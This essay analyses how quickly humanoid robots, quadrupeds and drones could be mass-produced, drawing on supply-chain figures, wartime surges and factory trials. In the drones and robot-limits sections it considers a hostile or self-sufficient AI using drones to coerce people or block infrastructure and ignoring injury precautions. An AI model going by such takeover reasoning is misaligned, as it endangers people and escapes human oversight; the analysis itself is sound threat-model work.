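Money is unlikely to be the main difficulty in expanding production. Gasgoo reports that Laifual set aside 55% of the roughly HK$1.1 billion from its share sale for new production facilities, including capacity for 800,000 more reducers a year. That is about $97 for each reducer of yearly capacity. Ten million humanoids a year, with 12 strain wave reducers each, would need 120 million reducers, and at the same rate the factories would cost about $12 billion. They would cost more if manufacturers all wanted the same machine tools at once. Gasgoo also reports that a newcomer needs at least three to five years to reach stable mass production.

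New manufacturing methods and new suppliers may increase supply. The German car-parts company Schaeffler intends to make strain wave gears for humanoids at scale from 2027 by forming the metal into shape, according to The Robot Report's *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027* (2026). The Robot Report also relays a claim by the American robot maker Figure that its suppliers can provide 3 million actuators over four years, enough for 100,000 robots. Both companies have a commercial interest in making these promises.

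### Hands, grippers and other shapes

The limit of 500,000 assumes a fairly simple robot without very dexterous hands. Denain and Rivière warn that elaborate hands could triple the number of reducers per robot or increase it even more. If each robot needed three times as many of every kind of reducer, the limit would fall to about 167,000.

Estimates of the number of actuators in Tesla's Optimus vary a lot. McKinsey counts 28 in the body and 50 in the two hands together, while Denain and Rivière count roughly 50 in each hand. If every finger actuator needed its own strain wave gear, the supply of 12 million gears would be enough for about 190,000 robots on McKinsey's count and 107,000 on Denain and Rivière's. Both figures are probably too low, because fingers can use other kinds of gear and don't need the large reducers used in thighs.

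But finger gears are very small, and existing factories mostly make larger ones. In the first half of 2026, only about 25,000 of the reducers Laifual shipped (10.6%) were 52 millimetres or smaller. Even if all of these had been small enough for fingers, they would have equipped only about 500 robots with 50 finger joints each.

Hands also wear out. Roland Berger reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in heavy use. A million robots with such hands, used heavily, would need more than a million new pairs every year, so part of the world's output of small gears and motors would go to repairs rather than new robots.

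Simpler designs would raise the limit on production. Denain and Rivière mention that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers by relying on better software, and they don't expect early work in warehouses and light manufacturing to need full dexterity. Robots on wheels wouldn't need heavily loaded leg joints. But if robots need fewer of one part, the supply of another may still limit production. If a wheeled robot needed two planetary reducers instead of six, there would be enough planetary reducers for 1.5 million robots, but the need for four cycloidal reducers per robot would still limit production to 500,000. Replacing the cycloidal reducers with strain wave gears would then raise the limit to 750,000, provided the world really does make 12 million strain wave gears.

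An AI system that could redesign robots around whatever parts were available would therefore be less constrained than a company committed to one model. Some robots can do without precision reducers. The Berkeley robot uses 3D-printed cycloidal gearboxes instead, though it is a small research robot that doesn't have to lift heavy boxes all day.

### When parts get more expensive

Learning curves apply when manufacturers can get materials freely, but governments can restrict supply. Powerful, compact motors need rare-earth magnets, usually made of an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron. McKinsey estimates that China does about 69% of rare-earth mining and 90% of magnet processing and refining. China has recently changed its export licensing, and Elon Musk has said that a magnet shortage affected Optimus production.

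Restrictions by importing countries can also raise costs. Roland Berger says that trade rules could exclude Chinese suppliers of 13 critical components, and that such rules can double or triple what a robot maker pays for the affected parts. If the $4,000 of motors and reducers in Roland Berger's advanced humanoid doubled or tripled in price, the robot's parts would cost $15,000 to $19,000 in total, up from $11,000. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, an alarmed appeal for American investment, estimates that an identical robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. The same fleet could therefore cost far more and take longer to build in one country than in another.

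More ordinary shortages usually have smaller effects. An index of aluminium prices in Laifual's listing document rose by 69% between 2020 and 2024, yet strain wave gears got cheaper. Memory chips became much more expensive in 2026, as Unitree noted in its prospectus, but the two consultancies estimate that the whole computer makes up only about 7% to 15% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. If more expensive memory raised the price of the computer by half, the parts would cost about 4% to 8% more. For AhaRobot, whose computing equipment costs more than its body, the same increase would add about 27%.

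## How fast production has grown under sudden demand

Even if robots could do most manual work and buyers had unlimited money, factories would need time to expand. Denain and Rivière estimate that if demand took off at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Drones are much further along. Ukraine alone makes millions a year, and the most common kind costs a few hundred dollars.

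### Output before any surge

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |

The doubling times come from the trend between 2022 and 2025. If every trend continued until 2031, the world would have some 75 million humanoids and 24 million quadrupeds. Denain and Rivière consider the humanoid figure much more speculative. It's easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from half a million to a million, and most humanoid buyers today want them for research or publicity. Doubling every six months also means quadrupling output every year, and by early 2026 Unitree was growing far more slowly than that.

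The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable, because their buyers put them to practical use. Chinese makers have also made them cheap, with an entry-level model that costs about $1,600, over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics charges for its own.

### Six past surges

To estimate how a sudden rise in demand would affect these trends, Denain and Rivière looked at six cases in which a war forced manufacturers to expand. For each case, they compared annual output growth before and after the shock. A growth factor of 2.8 means each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's.

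| Case | Yearly growth factor before | After | After ÷ before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |
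| World FPV drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |

They conclude that a shock multiplies the annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Quadruped output that doubles every 10 months grows 2^(12/10), or 2.3-fold, in a year. A shock would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold, so output would double about every 5 to 7 months.

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in output within a few years. On the present trend, the world will be making about 500,000 quadruped robots a year at the end of 2027. After three more years, production would reach about 17 million a year at the slower of the two growth rates, or about 64 million at the faster.

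The range of 1.4 to 2.2 leaves out two of the six cases, rubber and drones. The multiplier for drones would give about 10 million quadrupeds a year, and the one for rubber would give over 600 million. Rubber is a poor comparison because the industry started from almost nothing and makes a material rather than a machine. Even so, the result depends heavily on which cases one thinks are similar to robots.

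The method also assumes that a shock multiplies growth by the same factor in fast-growing and slow-growing industries. For robot arms, a factor of 1.4 would cut the doubling time from 98 months to about 20. That may well be right, but six cases aren't enough to tell.

### American aircraft, 1940 to 1944

The growth of American aircraft production is the best documented of these surges. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the US Army Air Forces' official history, gives the yearly figures.

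| Year | Military aircraft | Increase over previous year | Airframe weight (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | – | 25 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 222% | 90 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 146% | 315 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 80% | 759 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 12% | 1,101 |

The number of aircraft rose 16-fold in four years and their total weight 45-fold, because the planes got much bigger. Growth slowed every year. The military cut its orders after March 1944, which partly explains the last figure, but growth had already fallen a long way by then. A single growth factor for the whole period hides this slowdown and depends on the years chosen. The same history lists 4,416 fighters in 1941 and 38,873 in 1944, or growth of about 2.1-fold a year. Denain and Rivière's 2.8 must come from different years or a different count. Fighters supply the top of their range. With growth of 2.1 after the shock, the highest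 multiplier in the range would be the 1.7 for American tanks, and the upper estimate for quadrupeds in 2030 would fall by half, to about 32 million.

The American aircraft industry grew during the Second World War by switching to moving assembly lines. Before the war, skilled mechanics gathered the parts in one place and adjusted them as they built each plane. Assembly lines divided the job into steps that untrained people could learn, and the workforce, including suppliers, grew from perhaps 100,000 in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of labour to build a B-17 bomber in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. The bomber's average price fell from about $301,000 before 1942 to $188,000 in 1945.

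Something was always in short supply, though. From 1940 to 1942 it was often machine tools. A plant in Omaha that should have been fully equipped by January 1942 had only half its tools by then. Aluminium was the next serious shortage, lasting until the summer of 1943. Experienced managers and engineers were also scarce. In March 1943 the head of the Aircraft Production Board blamed bad management for the delays, while the Air Forces blamed a lack of materials.

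Two other problems would probably recur with robots. Manufacturers wanted to freeze their designs so that the lines could run steadily, but the planes kept needing changes because of what was learned in combat. The Air Forces therefore sent finished aircraft to modification centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. The rush for complete planes also left too few spare parts. By the summer of 1941 the Air Corps was taking apart about a fifth of its new planes to keep others flying. The number of robots built could likewise be much higher than the number in working order.

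The history lists development times for twelve main combat planes. Design of all twelve had begun by January 1941, eleven months before the United States entered the war. The planes begun after 1938 took about three years on average to go from the start of design to the 500th aircraft. If a surge in demand required a new kind of robot, such as one with better hands, some of that time would come before mass production could start.

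### The slow start at Willow Run

Ford's plant at Willow Run, Michigan, shows how long a capable manufacturer can take to make an unfamiliar product. The government asked Ford for 1,200 B-24 bombers in December 1940, and construction began in April 1941, according to Weber's *A Historical Perspective* (2001). The Ann Arbor District Library dates the start of production to November 1941, but the first bomber came off the line ten months later.

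The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* blames much of the production delay on the government's constant design changes, each of which required expensive alterations to the assembly line. Labour was the other main problem. The Northern Advocate's *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943) reports that more than 10,000 workers had left since the previous summer, half of them for the armed forces. Edsel Ford, president of the Ford Motor Company, told visiting senators that the plant would be making 20 bombers a day before the end of 1943.

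In April 1944 the plant made 453 bombers, or about 17 a day, which is nearly one an hour. But it reached this rate three years after construction began, and the rate was still below what Edsel Ford had promised for the previous year. Soon afterwards, as Ford was preparing to speed up further, the government cut its orders because it wanted a newer bomber.

Willow Run is a useful check on forecasts that start from the size of the car industry. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the writer Benjamin Todd reasons from the tonnes of goods that car factories produce, and is far more optimistic than Denain and Rivière. By weight, a car factory could make a great many robots, but Ford had all the floor space and money it needed at Willow Run and still started production later than most of the established aircraft makers.

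### Factories, and output in 2030

Denain and Rivière find that a new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build, or 6 to 9 at best. In most Western countries it takes two years or more, but converting an existing American car plant can take as little as 6 to 10 months. Their best example is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, though Tesla already knew how to make cars. Reaching high-volume production takes longer. Willow Run needed about 17 months to build its first bomber and another 19 to reach one an hour.

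Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space. Denain and Rivière base this estimate on RoboFab, Agility Robotics' 70,000-square-foot plant, which aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will reach 60% of that target, though it now makes only 150 to 500.

The estimate that these factories will need 40,000 to 120,000 workers may be too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and the same number of workers per square foot would give these factories nearly 800,000. Large factories should need fewer per square foot, and even 800,000 is less than half the workforce of the American aircraft industry in 1943, so a shortage of workers probably wouldn't prevent the expansion.

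If demand surged at the end of 2027, when production was about 200,000 humanoid robots a year, past growth rates alone would raise it to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière lower this estimate because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, and makers of reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, would have to expand at the same time.

| Yearly output at the end of 2030 | Clearly or probably achievable | Plausible | Very hard |
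|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–20 million | – |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The number of robots in existence would lag behind these rates. If humanoid output rose smoothly from 200,000 a year to 10 million, companies would have built about 7.5 million humanoids by the end of 2030. If it rose to only 2 million, they would have built about 2.3 million. If output then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million in late 2033 on the faster path and in early 2036 on the slower one. This would take longer if growth slowed, as it did for aircraft.

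The starting point of 200,000 a year is a guess, because it extends a trend that began with a few hundred robots. If the real figure at the end of 2027 were 50,000, everything after that would happen about a year later.

### Why robots might grow faster or slower than wartime industries

Wartime governments could tell companies what to do. In 1940 and 1941, many small American firms that could have made aircraft parts preferred to keep serving civilian customers. They switched when the government cut civilian production so sharply that they had no choice. The government also allocated steel, copper and aluminium. Robot makers would have to outbid other industries for workers, machine tools and materials unless a government intervened to help.

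On the other hand, robots that could do most manual work would be worth far more than tanks or shells, and the profits would attract more investment than any of the six cases did. Companies would also expect the demand to last, while arms makers have to worry that a war will end and leave them with useless factories.

Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, which is a large assumption if AI has just learned to do most physical work. *The Production Record* quotes a study which found that the time aircraft companies needed to build up their management was "one of the principal factors limiting the speed" of expansion. AI systems able to do the work of managers and engineers could remove much of that delay, because they can be copied quickly. They could also plan around shortages and find design faults before a factory had built its tooling.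 But better planning wouldn't supply missing machine tools or aluminium, so the gain would depend on how much of the delay came from people working out what to do. The estimate also mostly leaves out robots that help build more robots, which could speed up growth once there were enough of them.

These omissions make the 2030 figures a poor upper limit for a world with very advanced AI. They are more useful as an estimate of what companies could do with their current factories, suppliers and managers.

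### Drones are already cheap and plentiful

The drone case in the table of past surges is misleading. The table lists drones as the slowest of the six surges, at 1.32-fold growth a year, but Ukraine's output of FPV (first-person view) drones grew faster than anything in the table. An FPV drone is a small aircraft whose pilot steers by watching video from its camera, usually to crash it and the explosive it carries into a target. Just Security reports that Ukraine made 3,000 to 5,000 of these in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025, which is eight- to tenfold growth a year. The table's figure is close to the growth of all drones in Denain and Rivière's baseline, so it probably includes camera drones and other civilian models.

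This is partly because Ukraine started from almost nothing. Its production of drones of all kinds has grown more slowly, from 800,000 in 2023 to 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that the country was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million, as Struck-Feshchenko reports in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). He may have meant factories' capacity rather than their actual output.

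Deliveries to the army have certainly risen. By October 2026, the defence ministry's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025, Powers (2026) writes in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. (That is an increase of 270%, and it measures one agency's deliveries rather than the country's production.)

Ukrainian drone makers expanded without waiting for big new factories. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, reports that more than 160 companies make FPV drones and could together produce over 8 million a year. They made far fewer in 2025, although the army wanted more than it received. The Polish think tank OSW (2025) estimated that a brigade was using several hundred FPV drones a month and needed about 2,500. If the capacity figure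 is right, Ukraine had enough places to make drones but not enough money to buy them.

An FPV drone costs $300 to $400, according to Just Security. Larger ones, with ten-inch propellers, cost 10,000 to 35,000 hryvnias (very roughly $240 to $840), according to vctr.media's *The Hidden Costs of FPV Production* (2026). A billion dollars would buy at least 2.5 million of the basic kind, or about 41,000 humanoids at the average price Unitree charged in 2025. Long-range drones cost more. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Fire Point builds 100 attack drones every day, all day* reports that the Shaheds Russia launches at Ukrainian cities cost $50,000 or more each, and that Russia makes about 5,000 a month.

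Even these prices can jump when a part runs short. Some FPV drones trail a long optical fibre that carries the pilot's signals. In April 2026 a worldwide shortage made the fibre five to seven times as expensive and doubled the price of the drones that use it, according to the Ukrainian group StateWatch. If the other parts stayed the same price, the fibre had made up only about a fifth of the drone's cost before the shortage.

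An AI that wanted to use force would not have to wait for cheap machines. Ukraine's security council credits FPV drones with 60% of the Russian army's losses. Ukraine has an interest in praising its own weapons, but there is little doubt that they kill many people. Most of these drones still need a human pilot each. Decoux writes in *Becoming a Robot Superpower* that most have a limited autopilot and very few have more capable self-flying systems. This limitation is largely a matter of software, so it could change much faster than a fleet of humanoids could grow.

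Opponents can also build drones, and they can shoot down the attacker's. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, and one charity that buys them says they cost less than $2,000 each. In December 2026, Ukraine's commander-in-chief said his forces were now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones (Fenbert 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*), but he called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation".

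Drones would do little to make an AI self-sufficient. An FPV drone usually destroys itself on its first attack. A fleet of them could frighten people into obeying or stop others from reaching a power station, but it couldn't replace the station's transformers or staff a chip factory. Ground robots are still scarce even in Ukraine. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026) reports that the army had received 1,028 of them through the state's purchasing systems by mid-2026. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *95% of drones procured for the Defence Forces are Ukrainian-made* (2026) reports that one of those systems had delivered 485,000 drones and other items in less than five months.

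## What working robots can do, and what their work costs

Companies already pay far more than $30,000 for a robot that does its job well. Warehouses use Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a mobile arm that unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers, even though it costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robots' abilities for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026). Unitree's humanoids cost less than a tenth as much and mostly go to laboratories. Purchase price is therefore not what keeps robots out of most jobs today. How much work a robot finishes in an hour and how much human help it needs matter more.

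### Binder's payback sum

An employer comparing a robot with a worker needs to know what an hour of finished work costs:

cost per useful hour = (P/L + R + E + S) / (v × q)

P is the purchase price and L the number of hours the robot lasts. R, E and S are the costs of repair, energy and supervision for each hour it runs. The robot's speed as a fraction of a person's is v, and q is its success rate divided by a person's. A robot that works at half speed and succeeds 80% as often as a person does 0.4 hours' worth of work in an hour, so each useful hour costs 2.5 times as much as running the robot for an hour. (This counts a failure only as lost time. A smashed windscreen would cost more.)

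In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, considers a very favourable case in which a $30,000 robot replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock. The robot saves $720 a day and pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If it lasted three years, each useful hour would cost $1.14. This calculation leaves out repair, energy and supervision, and it assumes the robot has $30 worth of work to do every hour, including nights and weekends. A robot that replaced one person on a 40-hour week would take 25 weeks to pay for itself.

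Some of these omissions hardly matter in the future Binder describes, where AI can already do people's cognitive work. Adding $4 an hour for repairs and ten cents for electricity lengthens the payback period from six weeks to seven. Supervision, slowness and failure would lengthen it much more, but he assumes that capable AI will have dealt with them.

### Robots on the factory floor

BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, hosted one of the better-documented humanoid trials. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes how the company's robots took sheet-metal parts from racks and set them on a welding fixture, to within 5 millimetres, in ten-hour shifts. Over 11 months they ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Figure aimed for the robots to place all three parts in a cycle correctly over 99% of the time, and for no one to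 have to pause or reset a robot during a shift. The company doesn't say how often it met either target.

The totals give a rough measure of the robots' speed. BMW required them to load three parts every 84 seconds. At that pace, they could have loaded about 160,000 parts in 1,250 hours, and they loaded 56% of that number. They may have spent part of the time waiting for the line. But Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that BMW was testing a Figure humanoid on another job in August 2026, and that a BMW executive said humanoids are "still slower than humans".

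Two robots shared the work in the first trial, according to Assembly Magazine (2025), so each ran for about 625 hours on average. That is less than the 1,000 hours Binder's robot needs to pay for itself, and far too little to show how long such a machine lasts. The forearm failed most often, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model. The price of a robot also doesn't include the safety barriers, partitions and improved 5G coverage that BMW had to add to the factory, as described in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026).

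The Chinese electronics and car company Xiaomi reports that its humanoid robot, which loads self-tapping nuts in a car factory, improved in four months from a 90.2% success rate to 98%, one percentage point below human workers (TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026)). The line runs on a 76-second cycle (Parolari's *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* (2026)). If the robot makes one attempt per cycle, its failures fell from nearly five an hour to about one, compared with about one every two hours for a person.

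Two newer jobs, sorting console side panels and folding parts bins, were at 90% in July. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) reports that by November, Xiaomi's robots had worked a full eight-hour shift at the panel-sorting station and met the day's production requirement. They also corrected some of their own errors. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) adds that two robots covered the shift, and that observers questioned how much of the video showed the robots acting on their own.

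If a robot fails once an hour and a human colleague paid $30 an hour can fix it in two minutes, each failure costs only about $1. But if every human were gone, the robots would have to clear every failure themselves or stop. For a self-sufficient AI, the last 1% of failures could therefore matter more than the whole price of the robot.

Rivière and Denain give figures for several robots that are not humanoids, and some of these do better.

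| Robot and job | Success rate | Speed compared with a person | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA, folding over 850 napkins in 24 hours | 99.4% | about 60% | None during the run |
| Figure humanoid, sorting parcels for an hour | about 95% | about 25% | It recovered from its errors |
| Amazon's Vulcan arm, picking and stowing goods | over 99%, by roboticists' estimates | close to 100% | A person takes over items it can't handle |
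| Stretch, unloading boxes | over 99%, by the same estimates | apparently over 100% | An employee brings it to each container |

Estimates of robots' speed can differ widely. Figure's *Scaling Helix* reports 4.05 seconds per parcel, down from about 5 seconds three months earlier, and describes its robot as approaching human speed. Rivière and Denain watched an hour of uncut video and estimated that a Figure robot worked at about a quarter of an average worker's speed.

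DYNA's robots have also folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial laundry clients in three months, with 99% passing the quality check. Towels vary little, though. Commercial robots tend to work where an employer can control the surroundings, and many of these jobs suit a simpler machine than a humanoid. Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem".

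### The same robot with ordinary failures

These trials supply some of the numbers that Binder left out. If a $30,000 humanoid matched the speed of DYNA's napkin folder (60% of a person's) and the success rate of Xiaomi's nut loader (98%, compared with 99% for people), it would do 0.59 hours of a person's work in an hour.

The remaining figures have to be assumptions, because Figure's account of the BMW trial gives neither a repair bill nor a count of human interventions. Suppose the robot lasts 8,000 hours, which is about three years of ten-hour weekday shifts. Advanced robotic hands can wear out within a year of heavy use, so allow $4 an hour for repairs, or about a third of the purchase price each year. Electricity costs about ten cents an hour. One person paid $30 an hour looks after five robots, which adds $6. Then:

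(3.75 + 4.00 + 0.10 + 6.00) / 0.59 ≈ $23 per useful hour

This is still cheaper than the worker, but it is 20 times Binder's figure. The robot would pay for itself after about 3,900 hours, or 18 months of ten-hour shifts instead of six weeks.

| Change to this example | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|
| None | $23 |
| The robot costs half as much | $20 |
| The robot is free | $17 |
| It works as fast as a person | $14 |
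| It needs no supervision | $13 |
| Installation costs another $45,000 | $33 |
| One person can look after only two robots | $38 |

Making the robot free would save less than either making it as fast as a person or removing the supervisor. With one supervisor for every two robots, a robot that was free to buy would still cost more than the worker it replaced. According to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), a robot's purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost of deploying it, so the installation figure isn't extreme.

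There may also be limits to how far the price can fall. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), thinks machines that move real loads might become only four times cheaper, because a smaller machine can't lift what a person lifts. In this example, that price cut would lower the cost of a useful hour from $23 to $19.

Price matters for robots that are already fast and reliable. If Stretch costs $400,000 and lasts 20,000 hours, the purchase price alone comes to $20 an hour. Halving that price would make the robot worth buying for many more warehouses.

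### Unfamiliar tasks

A robot that can do only one job must be trained again for each new one. In September 2025, roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 tasks that most eight-year-olds can do, such as making a peanut butter sandwich or turning a sock right side out. Three and a half months later, the company Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done ten of them. The robots succeeded 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person. Training for the sock task alone took 176 recorded examples, about eight hours of a person steering the robot.

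If the $30,000 robot from the example above worked at a fifth of human speed and succeeded 52% of the time, it would cost about $133 per useful hour. Even if the robot itself were free, a useful hour would still cost $97, more than three times as much as an hour of the worker's time.

Results in unfamiliar places have improved quickly. Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes where it had not trained them. Salvador reports that they finished the whole task in 56% of trials. A version that had the same training on these tasks, but had not first learned from Figure's large collection of human behaviour, did so in 9%. Physical Intelligence has also shown a model cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to it, though it often needs more than one try. Rivière and Denain note that its training data came from about 104 homes, and that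 the model did almost as well as one trained in the test homes.

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, a 2026 paper about training robots by estimating how likely they are to succeed, reports a test in which a robot had to pick a carrot off a moving conveyor and put it on a plate. The robot succeeded in 32 of 50 attempts after ordinary training on examples, and in 42 of 50 after practice with the new method. Under unfamiliar conditions, better software alone raised its successes from 8 to 17 out of 25.

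Many robot tests are too small to measure reliability. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) criticises the field for usually running fewer than 15 trials per test. A robot that failed 18% of the time would have about a one-in-20 chance of getting through 15 trials without a mistake. Passing such a test is therefore very weak evidence that a robot could meet a factory's requirement of 99% success.

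Training for new tasks is also getting shorter. The companies Generalist and Skild AI announced in August 2026 that their latest models could learn a task from a single demonstration. Galbot's robots in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse need five minutes of training for each new product. One of them took around 40 seconds to put a box in a chute, although the company says newer ones are twice as fast.

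Long jobs are harder because errors accumulate. A robot that completes each step 98% of the time gets through a 50-step job without an error only 36% of the time, so it has to notice and correct its mistakes. Gasgoo reports that Xiaomi's robots now carry out household sequences lasting more than 30 minutes, with over 50 tasks across three rooms, but it gives no success rate.

Language models could help here by planning the work while a separate model moves the arms. Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help them keep track of what they have done, and Elon Musk has described his company's Grok model as a future coordinator for Optimus. Binder points out that language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. These examples don't include success rates, so they are weaker evidence than the factory trials.

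Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, expects robot companies to supply the skills for tasks that take five to ten minutes, and general AI companies to supply the plans for longer jobs. If the work divides that neatly, progress in general AI will carry over to robots quickly. Understanding AI doubts that the work will divide this way, because people often learn something in the middle of a job that changes the plan.

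### Is the problem the software or the body?

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoids aren't very useful yet. Cotra leans towards blaming the software, which she thinks was also what held back self-driving cars. Lee puts more weight on the hardware, because the robots have clumsy hands, break down and cost too much to repair. The answer matters a great deal for timing, because better software can spread much faster than better hands.

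Binder argues that "hardware is not the bottleneck". Factory robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and later used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. If a machine can do a job under a skilled person's control, its hardware must be good enough for that job. Binder also points to amputees who farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

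This is strong evidence that machines can do skilled physical work, but weaker evidence about cheap humanoids, since a surgical robot is a specialised and expensive machine. There are some examples closer to the point. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a party in 2024, almost certainly with people steering them. 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot, NEO, whose owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise tasks it doesn't know. (This makes economic sense only if the robot needs help occasionally or the expert's time is cheap.)

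A robot's failure at a task under remote control is weaker evidence of what its body can do than a success would be, because the operator usually feels almost nothing through the robot's fingers and can do little more than open and close its hand. A skilled AI with direct access to every sensor and motor might do better with the same body.

Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, thinks the missing sense of touch is the main problem. Brooks co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, he writes, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. The Unitree hand has only 94 sensors. Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers already knew how to record them and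 pick out the useful signals. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, so he expects robots that learn from videos to learn the wrong thing.

Brooks cites an experiment in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles several matches and takes about four times as long. Brooks concludes that robots will need far better touch for such jobs. But she did light the match, so the experiment also supports Binder's view that intelligence can make up for poor hands if speed isn't important, though she could still feel with the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice. At Binder's $1.14 an hour, a robot four times slower than a person would still cost under $5 for the work a person does in an hour.

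Robot makers have started to respond to the criticism about touch. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a model that uses fingertip touch sensors and palm cameras, and Xiaomi combined vision with touch to reach its 98% (Clubic's *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine* (2026)). But better software alone can't fix hands that wear out, and Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

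The rest of the body has similar problems. A robotics analyst told a podcast in July 2026 that Unitree's G1 can work for five to 15 minutes before its motors need ten minutes to cool. It therefore works only 33% to 60% of the time, which raises its cost per useful hour as much as running at 33% to 60% of its normal speed would. Several of Agility Robotics' humanoids fell over when they crouched, because a circuit board in the leg had slowly bent over thousands of steps until a cable came loose. Figure's newest humanoid walked on a treadmill for nine days in October 2026 (Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026)), which is encouraging for the legs, but it drew power from a cable and did no work with its hands.

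Some of these obstacles would matter less to a hostile AI than to an employer. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, because a robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass and falls with at least eight times the energy. Agility keeps its robots in enclosures for the same reason. An AI that didn't care about injuring people could ignore these precautions. It could also redesign the work to suit its robots. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could do most tasks if somebody gave the world's machines bigger knobs.

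Most of the recent gains in the trials came from software, since the same robot bodies went from 9% to 56% in unfamiliar homes and from 90% to 98% in a factory. Much better AI would probably make many existing robots useful for picking, carrying and sorting almost at once, but work that needs dexterous fingers for thousands of hours would probably also require better hands.

### How much data robots need

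Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks training data is the largest obstacle. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train large language models (The Robot Report, *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, 2025). A person steering a robot for eight hours produces only eight hours of data. Xiaomi trained its model on 100,000 hours of robot data, according to Maxam's *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (2026). That is about 11 years, roughly one nine-thousandth of Goldberg's figure.

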